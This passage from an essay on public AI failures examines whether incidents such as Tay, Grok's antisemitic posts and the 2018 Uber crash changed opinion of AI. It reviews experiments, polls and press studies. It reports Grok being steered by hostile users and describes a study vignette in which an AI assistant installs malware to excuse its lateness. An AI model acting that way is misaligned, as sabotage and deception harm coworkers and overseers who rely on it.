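If xAI's account is right, a bad instruction caused Grok's failure, whereas people usually attribute Tay's to learning from its users. A system that learns from users stores what they teach it, so the damage can build up and spread to later conversations, and engineers have to find and remove it. A bad instruction comes from the company, takes effect everywhere at once, and stops working when somebody deletes it. Because the instruction is fixed text, engineers can also test it on a few hundred hostile threads before release. Such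 a test is less reliable for a system that keeps learning, because its behavior may change after the test.

Users still played a part in Grok's failure. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and eager to please. Hostile users can partly control what a model writes if it imitates the tone of a thread, much as they could with Tay's repeat command. Neither system has to retain anything afterwards for this to work.

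Bad output can also recur without the model learning it. A week after the incident, xAI explained that the new version, Grok 4, sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the jokes about its predecessor.

Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission over the posts, and a Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's content after it generated insults about President Erdoğan. On July 14, six days after Grok posted praise of Hitler, the Pentagon announced that xAI was one of four companies to receive AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

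## Why one failure can count against AI in general

The tweets that compared Tay to Skynet can't show whether the chatbot changed anyone's opinion of AI. Experimenters can test for such a change by randomly assigning people to read about a failure or about something else. If the two groups then judge other AI systems differently by more than chance would explain, reading about the failure caused the difference.

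### An algorithm's mistake and a person's

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether one failure affects how people judge others of the same kind, in 13 experiments with 3,724 people and with plans published before the data were collected. In the first experiment, 205 people read a news article about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care had fallen from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate disability benefits in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

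Psychologists often report such a difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Here *d* was 0.36. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The effect is real but modest. It was nearly the same size in a sample of 300 people matched to the American population by age, sex and ethnicity (0.35) and among 202 people with a background in computing (0.34).

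Everyone in the experiments read about a failure, so no comparison group showed what people thought of benefits algorithms before hearing any bad news. If participants already expected algorithms to do worse than people at this job, some of the difference would have existed without the article. Three later experiments gave everyone the same starting figure by telling them that 35 to 40 percent of all benefit calculations are wrong. But that figure covered algorithms and people together, so it doesn't completely solve the problem.

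The participants also generalized only between similar systems, from one benefits algorithm to another that did the same job in a different state. Someone can do that without thinking any worse of chatbots or driverless cars.

### Why AI systems seem alike

Longoni and colleagues explain the effect with an old finding from social psychology, that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. People who hear about one careless clerk can think of many careful ones. They have no such variety of algorithms in mind, so when one fails, they assume the next will too.

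To check this, the researchers asked 502 people how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this kind of work were to each other. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in ratings of future failure. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because participants answered the similarity questions after the question about failure. Someone who has just predicted that a second algorithm will fail may call algorithms alike to justify that answer. A better test first changes how similar people think algorithms are, then measures whether their predictions change. In an experiment with 403 people, some participants also read that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. In another, with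 304 people, some participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision.

| What participants read | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|
| A failure, with no further note | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| A failure, with a note that the systems (or people) differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| A failure, in the experiment on oversight | 5.39 | 4.60 |
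| The same, but a person makes the final decision | 4.30 | Not tested |

The note about contractors lowered the rating for the second algorithm by 0.64 points and removed any reliable difference between algorithms and people. Since the note didn't mention accuracy, this is the best evidence in the series that people had been generalizing and did not simply have a low opinion of algorithms. But the wording was heavy-handed. The note said these algorithms would be hard to put in one group, and some readers may just have given the answer it suggested.

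A second check catches errors, which explains the result on oversight more simply than group psychology does. The result is still useful to anyone who has to introduce a system soon after a similar one has failed.

In an experiment with 400 people, participants generalized more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but the difference was reliable only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.41, so the effect did not depend on a small group of technophobes.

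The researchers also told 299 people about benefits miscalculated by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked how strongly they expected another of the same kind to fail. The rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Earlier work they cite found that a harmful mistake damages a brand less when an algorithm made it than when a person did. If both findings hold outside the laboratory, a company that blames its algorithm may protect its own reputation but damage that of other companies' AI.

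Participants in these experiments knew that an algorithm was responsible because they read it in the text. Newton buyers had no such prompt, so this kind of spillover could occur only among those who already thought of the device as AI.

### A chatbot that sabotages its office

Incompetence and bad conduct may differ in how they affect the reputation of other AI. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied bad conduct and included the kind of comparison group that the benefits experiments lacked. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind, which got coworkers into trouble. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software by the usual procedure and nothing went wrong.

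Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do immoral things, such as breaking the law against orders. They answered the same questions about chatbot assistants, or human personal assistants, in general. The ratings of both groups rose after sabotage. The increase was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

The second study, with 684 people, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal and asked about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the sabotage affected opinions of AIs but not of humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group ratings were:

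| Assistant in the story | Group that participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Unnamed person | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AI named Ezal | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Human named Ezal | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The increase for AI was almost as large when the question covered all AI as when it covered only chatbot assistants. For humans, the increase nearly disappeared when the question covered the whole species instead of one occupation. The "double standard" in the title therefore comes mainly from respondents' refusal to condemn humanity because of one bad assistant, though they were quite willing to condemn personal assistants as a group.

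This fits the idea that people see AI as a single narrow category, about as uniform as an occupation. Manoli and colleagues offer that explanation only tentatively because they changed three things between the studies: they named the assistant, broadened the groups, and had everyone rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have weakened the spillover among humans. They also did not measure how uniform participants thought each group was.

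Although AI was "judged more harshly", it had started with a better reputation than humans. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general (3.61 versus 4.15). Participants also became less willing to say that AIs deserve respect and decent treatment, and the average fell from 4.28 to 3.65. Their belief that AIs would do good things fell much less, from 4.95 to 4.73.

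The analysis left out about 18 percent of the recruits, many because they could not correctly say whether the assistant was a human or an AI. They evidently found it hard to imagine a chatbot that plots to avoid work. Few of the public failures in this history involved anything like malice. Tay, which insulted people in public, is closer to this scenario than a device that misreads handwriting.

### Mistakes that no person would make

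People forgive some errors more easily than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI's mistakes by how hard the task would be for a person. They call this human projection.

The habit works well with people because they tend to learn easier skills before harder ones. A student who can't add 7 and 5 almost certainly can't do calculus. But an AI's abilities may not follow the same order. The researchers gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for adult volunteers, but it failed about as often on problems that nearly every adult solved as on those that most adults got wrong. Later models are much better at mathematics, so these figures don't describe current AI, but the experiments measured how people interpret such a pattern.

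A numerical example, with invented figures, shows how the mistake arises. Suppose an agent is either strong or weak, and an observer is at first 80 percent sure that it is strong. The chances of a correct answer are:

| | Strong person | Weak person | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 98% | 70% | 82% | 50% |
| Hard problem | 60% | 20% | 82% | 50% |

The agent now gets an easy problem wrong. Strong people do this 2 percent of the time and weak people 30 percent, so the error is 15 times as likely to come from a weak person. The odds that the agent is strong were 4 to 1 and become 4 to 15, which is a probability of about 21 percent. An observer who reasons in this way will expect the agent to solve a hard problem with a probability of

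0.21 × 0.60 + 0.79 × 0.20 ≈ 28 percent.

If the agent is an AI, the observer should use the AI columns. A strong AI fails 18 percent of the time and a weak one 50 percent, so the odds fall only to 1.44 to 1, or about 59 percent. The probability that it solves the hard problem is

0.59 × 0.82 + 0.41 × 0.50 ≈ 69 percent.

After one failure on an easy problem, the first observer gives up on a system that would solve more than two-thirds of hard problems. If the system had failed a hard problem instead, the observer would still have been 67 percent sure that it was strong. This may partly explain why the Newton's errors in reading handwriting were so damaging, since nearly every buyer could read and probably found it easy.

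Real people made a milder form of this mistake. In an experiment with 911 participants, people on average gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65 percent chance of solving the hardest, although its true success rate was roughly the same on both. Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one more problem and revised an earlier prediction. A failure on an easy problem lowered their predictions by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, as calculated from the published estimates.

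Successes on hard problems impressed people more than successes on easy ones, by about 13 points. Human projection can therefore also make people overestimate AI. If a chatbot passes a difficult professional exam, people may trust it with simple jobs that it does badly.

A further experiment tested whether experience corrects the error. Each of the 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and was told after each one whether the choice had succeeded. People solved more of the easy problems (78 percent against 66) and the AI solved more of the hard ones (66 percent against 23), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a humanlike presentation, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black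 box". An earlier run with 309 people also found less of this overuse with the black box, but no increase in the number who chose the best policy. The researchers think those participants had not realized which problems were hard for people.

The same researchers studied the question in a real product, Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions with advice that human staff have checked. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install it is useless, but a person might have misunderstood the question the same way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger.

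In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three good answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. For half of them, the useless answers were understandable mistakes, and for the rest they were strange. Other parents had rated the two sets equally unhelpful. Strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than understandable ones did, and their trust by 75 percent more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of articles. Among those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49 percent chose Dewey, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones.

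These experiments only partly explain how one failure can lead people to judge AI in general, because they concern several tasks for the same system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they are not. However, in a 2024 study that Dreyfuss and Raux discuss, people used a language model's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. People may also hesitate to generalize between different systems, such as from a handwriting recognizer to a translation program.

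### Trust before and after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had already found that people are quick to give up on an algorithm that errs. They ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions.

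The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw how the model did on 15 students, another made its own predictions and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose between the model's predictions and their own for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each prediction that came close enough. People who had seen the model's results, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. Choosing their own predictions earned them less, because the model was more accurate.

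Algorithm aversion differs from spillover because it concerns the system that made the mistakes. Someone can abandon a bad navigation app and try another the same day. The two also seem to have different causes. If a general dislike of algorithms had produced the results on government benefits, a note about different contractors should not have removed the difference.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appears to contradict the finding on aversion. Its 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved 45 percent of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30 percent when it was attributed to people (*d* = 0.42). Someone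 who first guessed 143 pounds would thus move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

The result held for predictions about hit songs and romantic attraction. The team described the attraction experiment to 199 people, including active researchers in the field, who predicted the opposite. People's appreciation of algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the advice less than laypeople did, which made their answers worse.

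The two sets of findings mostly fit together. Nobody in the weight experiment saw the algorithm make a mistake before using its advice. Logg and colleagues also point out that in the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors. A public failure is dangerous because it shows people those errors before they have ever used the system.

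Mistakes don't always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey themselves reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly.

Recent work has not settled how common algorithm aversion is. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of situations. Many moved toward the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several possible causes of aversion besides visible errors, including a wish for perfect predictions and a belief that algorithms ignore individual circumstances.

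*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the American public and people from the military academy at West Point used a decision-support system that was sometimes wrong. The public failed to follow correct advice 45.1 percent of the time and the West Point group 44.4 percent, so a military education apparently made no difference. The study counts every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, which it describes as a narrow measure. Some participants may have rejected the advice because they trusted what they saw themselves, and they might have rejected the same advice from a human.

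### When generalizing is reasonable

It is sometimes reasonable to hold one system's failure against another, because the two may share a language model, training data, a supplier or a method that makes a fault in one evidence about the other. Suppose a fault appears in 90 percent of products built on the failed product's model and in 10 percent of the rest. If there is an even chance that a second product uses that model, the chance that it has the fault is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 percent. A customer who learns that the models are different should lower the estimate to 10 percent, much as participants did when they read about the different contractors.

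Whether a failure should count against other AI products depends more on its cause than on how bad it looked. If xAI was right that a few lines of instructions caused Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the posts reveal a lot about how xAI checked its instructions and little about other companies' chatbots. A weakness in the underlying model would be a reason to worry about every product built on it. The public usually hears about the bad output first and the cause much later, if at all.

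Longoni and colleagues think government systems are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies either build their own or hire different contractors. That is a fair point about the average pair of agencies, but a Kentucky resident who knows nothing about the state's supplier still has some reason to worry after a failure in Arkansas, because officials under similar pressure may buy similar software and test it equally badly. The experiments show that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but not how much generalizing would have been justified.

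Inexperience can also produce a double standard without any prejudice. Suppose someone has come across four AI systems, one of them bad, and 400 people, 100 of them bad. If they judge both groups by the share of bad cases, one more bad case raises that share from 25 to 40 percent for AI, but only from 25 to 25.2 percent for people. Manoli and colleagues similarly speculate that people don't yet have enough experience of AI to hold stable views about its morals. If they are right, spillover should shrink as people use more systems and learn how much they differ, and it would have been stronger in 1993 or 2016 than it is today. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

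### Do the reactions last?

Even if all these results are correct, they may not matter in practice. Most participants only read a short text and answered some questions. An opinion recorded a minute after bad news may be gone within a week, and people who say they distrust a technology often use it anyway.

In three of the benefits studies, with 700 participants in all, people who had read about an algorithm's failure also said they would be less likely to apply for a public service that used one (*d* between 0.27 and 0.55). But the situation was imaginary, and a family that needs the money may apply whatever it thinks of the software. The business school experiment is stronger evidence about behavior because people gave up real money to avoid the model, though only a few dollars and within the same session.

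Only the experiment with Dewey followed people after they had left. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the parents who had seen understandable mistakes (about 15 people) used the chatbot, compared with 1.3 percent of those who had seen strange ones (about 6 people). The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.045), and one more user in the second group would have made it insignificant. The measure also can't distinguish a lasting loss of trust from a decision on the first day not to use the chatbot, and it concerns the chatbot that made the mistakes, not AI in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that future research follow up after weeks or months.

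Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model gives a reason to expect some bad impressions of AI to last. In the model, a person who never tries an AI never sees it succeed, so any belief about it, however pessimistic, can survive indefinitely. This fits someone who stopped using a Newton in 1993 and never tried the better handwriting recognizer of 1995.

The model leaves out other sources of information, such as colleagues, reviews and AI built into products people already own. Using a good system can also change people's minds quickly. In the Georgia Tech experiment on unrequested help, people who disliked Clippy came to like a better assistant in about 15 minutes. Spillover should therefore last longest for technologies that people can easily avoid, such as a handheld computer or an optional assistant, and fade sooner for those they encounter every day.

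## Whether the failures changed public opinion

In experiments, people who have just read about one system's failure expect similar systems to fail too. To find out whether a real failure changed public opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after it, and again months later to see whether the change lasted. The pollster would also need a comparison group, such as people who never heard of the failure, because opinion changes for many reasons at once.

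Suppose, with invented figures, that distrust of chatbots rises from 40 to 50 percent among people who heard about a failure and from 40 to 46 percent among people who didn't. Hearing about the failure then accounts for about 4 of the 10 points, if distrust would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. That is a big assumption, since people who hear about one failure tend to follow the rest of the news too.

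Nobody seems to have collected such data on the Newton or the Office Assistant. As late as 2016, Fast and Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, knew only of recent polls about AI, which nobody had repeated over time. They studied newspaper articles instead. (This is the Horvitz who led Lumière.)

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz searched the more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016 and kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph, on scales of 1 to 5, for how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked specific hopes and concerns, such as better health care or losing control of AI. An article counted as optimistic if its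 average rating was above 3 and as pessimistic if it was below.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Concern that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when the Times described an industry in "retrenchment" after it had failed to keep its promises. This peak is the clearest effect of any failure on the coverage, and it came five years before Apple released the Newton. Many later articles that raised the same concern were describing earlier disappointments.

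There is at most weak evidence that the Newton affected the newspaper's coverage of AI. "Handwriting" was one of the keywords most closely associated with AI articles from 1990 to 1994, so the newspaper did sometimes connect the two subjects. But a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify, and those could have appeared before the Newton went on sale. Coverage had already been falling for years when it reached its low point in 1995, so that low point is weak evidence of an effect from the Newton or Microsoft Bob. A fall in coverage also means that the newspaper had lost interest in AI, not that it disapproved of it.

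The study includes only paragraphs that mention AI or robots, so it left out any that mocked the Newton without mentioning either. It can therefore detect damage to AI's reputation only where a writer had already connected the product with AI, and that connection is the first premise of the argument.

Fast and Horvitz list no keywords about office software for 1995 to 1999, but they list only a sample, so the Office Assistant's absence proves little. The list does include chess, because of the computer Deep Blue's matches against Garry Kasparov. Tay appeared about two months before their data end, too late for the data to show a trend after its release. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI had already more than tripled since the 1980s, so Tay can't have started that rise.

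The counts of specific concerns are also rough. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if any of the three workers chose it. When they checked this rule on the concern about military uses, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in 30 years, an average of fewer than eight a year, so a real reaction to one product could be hard to distinguish from random variation.

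News coverage is an imperfect measure of public opinion because editors choose what to print, and an optimistic article about AI may not make its readers more optimistic. Fast and Horvitz checked one of their trends against posts from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large online forum. They trained a program on the labeled newspaper paragraphs to find posts about losing control of AI, and these became more common on Reddit too. This suggests that the newspaper reflected at least one worry that was growing elsewhere, but Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public.

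The study had only short summaries of Times articles from before 1986. Only 40 of these mentioned AI, the first in 1977, eleven years after the ALPAC report on machine translation. Few readers can have thought of that report as a failure of "AI", a term the newspaper hardly used.

### The fatal Uber crash of March 2018

The before-and-after evidence is much better for driverless cars. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Customers could not yet use the car, but the crash was a serious public failure of AI.

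The polling company Morning Consult had asked about 2,200 adults in January whether self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, and it repeated the question two weeks after the crash. *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) reports that the share who called them less safe rose from 36 to 50 percent. Only 60 percent had heard anything about the crash. If opinions changed only in that group, the increase within it was about 23 points.

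Some of the change may have come from another accident. On March 23 a Tesla driver in California died when the car hit a highway median with its Autopilot system on, and 40 percent of respondents had heard of that crash. Autopilot assists a driver, who has to keep watching the road, whereas Uber was testing a car that would drive itself. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that the public often lumps all such vehicles together.

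*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey of 1,409 responses from American adults about automated vehicles. The survey began roughly two weeks before the crash and ran until April 30. After the crash, people's general impression of the vehicles, their trust, their acceptance and their sense of safety all dropped significantly. The first three returned to their earlier levels within about a month, but the sense of safety had not recovered when the survey ended, six weeks after the crash.

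This is the best available evidence on how long a reaction lasts, and it suggests that people can go back to trusting and accepting a technology while still thinking it less safe than before. The study had no comparison group, though, and six weeks is too short to show whether the loss of perceived safety was permanent.

The reaction on social media was stronger. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, analyzed 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two crashes. The share of negative tweets rose from 14 to 46 percent for self-driving technology, but only from 19 to 30 percent for Uber. The technology's reputation seems to have suffered more than the company's, but most tweets about Uber are probably about taxi rides, which would dilute the measured effect on the company. Any tweet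 reporting a death is also likely to count as negative, whatever its writer thinks of driverless cars.

When asked directly whether the crash changed their opinion, most people say it didn't. In the survey behind *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, 442 people reported no change, 263 had become more negative and 21 more positive. Of the people who knew nothing about the technology, 54 percent had become more negative, compared with 26 percent of those extremely familiar with it. This difference fits the explanation that people generalize most from a single case when they know few others.

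A fatal crash doesn't always move opinion this much. A Tesla driver died in May 2016 while using Autopilot, and the news came out on June 30. Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016) reported that consumers' interest in self-driving cars then fell by about three points, which could easily be chance in a survey of some 1,500 people. Awareness of the technology rose by about ten points.

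### Did the fear last?

AAA, the American motorists' association, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car:

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, three weeks after the Uber crash | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributed the ten-point rise in fear after the crash to "high-profile incidents". The rise was larger than sampling error would explain, since The Detroit Bureau (2018) gives a margin of four points for the April poll of 1,014 drivers. But fear had been even higher in early 2017, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). It then fell 15 points within a year, and no event as dramatic as the crash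 accounts for that drop. If fear can change that much without such an event, the crash may not explain all of the later ten-point rise.

Whether the effect lasted also depends on the baseline. A year after the crash, AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reported fear at 71 percent, eight points above late 2017 but seven points below early 2017. By 2022, fear had fallen below both 2017 levels. It then rose 13 points in a single year, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA* (2023), an increase that the 2018 crash is unlikely to explain.

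Comparisons over the whole period are also risky because AAA may have changed the way it asked. That could explain why the share of drivers who were unsure how they felt rose from 7 percent in 2018 to 25 percent in 2024, a figure Carey gives in *AAA*. The share who would trust a self-driving car fell from 20 percent in 2018 to 9 percent in 2024, then rose to 13 percent in 2025. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* is the source for the 2024 and 2025 figures on trust.

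The Miami Herald reports that in Gallup's polling, 19 percent of Americans wanted to own or lease a driverless car in 2026, unchanged from 2018. The share who considered such cars the safest option fell from 18 to 13 percent.

Surveys by the motorists' association's research foundation, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, come closest to providing a comparison group. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars over those years but more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains. If failures of driverless cars had turned people against automation in general, comfort with driverless trains should have fallen too. The decline was limited to cars, at least among drivers who knew something about the subject.

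People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 and reported in *America meets the self-driving car* that 72 percent of those who had ridden in one would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of those who hadn't. Only 7 percent of adults had taken a ride. Some of the gap must come from nervous people avoiding the cars, so changed minds probably account for only part of it. Avoiding the cars would also help people's old fears persist.

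These surveys show that a fatal failure can lower the public's opinion of one application for at least several weeks, but none of them included questions about AI as a whole. A chatbot's insults or a misread note would be unlikely to have a larger or longer effect.

### Concern about AI and the use of it

The longest regular series on AI itself comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these results:

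| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern about AI came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while ChatGPT was becoming a commercial success. It was the largest jump on record. Galactica failed in the same period, but far fewer people encountered it. ChatGPT's own errors may have contributed to the increase, but the timing does not support the idea that an older failure caused it.

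The series starts too late to show whether Tay affected public opinion. Fast and Horvitz mention two polls from 2015 and 2016 that found more optimism than pessimism about AI, the reverse of Pew's result in 2021. Opinion may have turned in the years between, which included both Tay and the Uber crash, but the pollsters asked different questions, which could also explain the difference.

Use of AI grew while concern about it stayed high. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. About a quarter used them every day. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Yet 40 percent of Pew's respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over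 the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected a positive one.

Some chatbot users must also be skeptics. In the same survey, 71 percent thought that AI would make their personal information less secure. If 49 percent use chatbots, at least 20 percent of all adults both use them and hold that belief.

Many of these people are probably judging AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on society. A student can find a chatbot useful for an essay and still think that schools would be better off without it. Thirty percent of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 percent of adults said that chatbots hurt it. People were also less negative about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society, with 31 percent expecting a negative effect on themselves and 23 percent a positive one.

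People also need less trust to use a tool than to approve of it. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten is still useful when its answers are easy to check. Sometimes people use AI without much choice. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and some employees use AI software that their employer bought.

These figures narrow the fourth premise, because AI has spread despite distrust. If early failures did leave a lasting dislike of AI, it hasn't stopped half of American adults from using chatbots, but it could still affect how they vote or what they allow AI to decide.

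### What people say they are worried about

The polling firm Civiqs asked Americans in 2025 whether they trusted AI to be safe, and 65 percent did not. It then asked in what ways AI was unsafe, let people answer in their own words and sorted each answer by its main concern. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports the result:

| Main concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% |
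| Malicious use | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Jobs and other economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI acting on its own, as in the *Terminator* films | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental impact | 2% |
| Education and cheating | 1% |

Mistakes are the most common concern, and the one that a failed product would most directly cause. One respondent wrote that AI "has given me incorrect information on several occasions." But such people are describing chatbots they use now, and being misled by those is enough to explain their distrust without earlier failures such as the Newton. The category also includes people who worry about others using AI to spread falsehoods.

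Premature releases could also add to some other concerns. One person who wanted more regulation thought that companies were "moving too fast to chase profit", and a chatbot like Tay could reinforce a belief that AI is biased. Even if every answer about mistakes, regulation and bias came from a failed product, however recent, such failures would explain 40 percent of the answers.

Half of the answers concern malicious use, dependence, jobs, deepfakes and machines that act on their own. All of these dangers grow as AI improves. Early failures may even have eased these worries, because someone who remembers AI mainly as Microsoft's paperclip assistant, which misjudged what users wanted, has less reason to fear that AI will take over office work.

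Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. The most common reason in this group, given by 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18 percent mentioned its effect on accurate information, 17 percent the difficulty of controlling it, and 11 percent crime and other misuse.

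The ranking of these worries depends heavily on the question. Only 9 percent of the answers Civiqs collected were mainly about jobs and the economy, but when Pew asked directly about jobs in June 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. People may not think of unemployment when a pollster asks about safety. Worry about jobs is therefore a stronger rival explanation for distrust than the Civiqs table suggests. It is also the only one of these worries that has clearly grown in a repeated survey since 2024.

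Hardly anyone mentioned data centers in the 2025 answers, unless the 2 percent who named the environment had them in mind. Data centers may matter more now, since Pandey listed political defeats over them among the causes of the decline in trust in autumn 2026. But concern about AI had already reached its present level three years earlier, so data centers can't explain the original rise.

About six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Products released too early give people a reason for this distrust, but so do data breaches and layoffs, and no survey has separated the effects of each.

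Fiction is the hardest of these causes to isolate because it affects how people interpret real failures. The Twitter users who compared Tay to Skynet already had the *Terminator* films in mind. Without the films, some of them might have seen a badly tested chatbot instead of a threat. In such cases the fear depended on both the fiction and the failure, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage of it to each.

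If the oldest failures had a lasting effect on public opinion, concern about AI should be highest among people who were adults at the time. Adults aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were in their twenties or early thirties when the Office Assistant appeared, and many must have used it at work. Pew found them the least concerned of all age groups, at 47 percent. Concern has grown fastest among adults under 30, from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, and nearly all of them were born after Office 97 went on sale. Age groups differ in too many other ways for this comparison to rule out a small effect, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

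## How fear of another failure affected later releases

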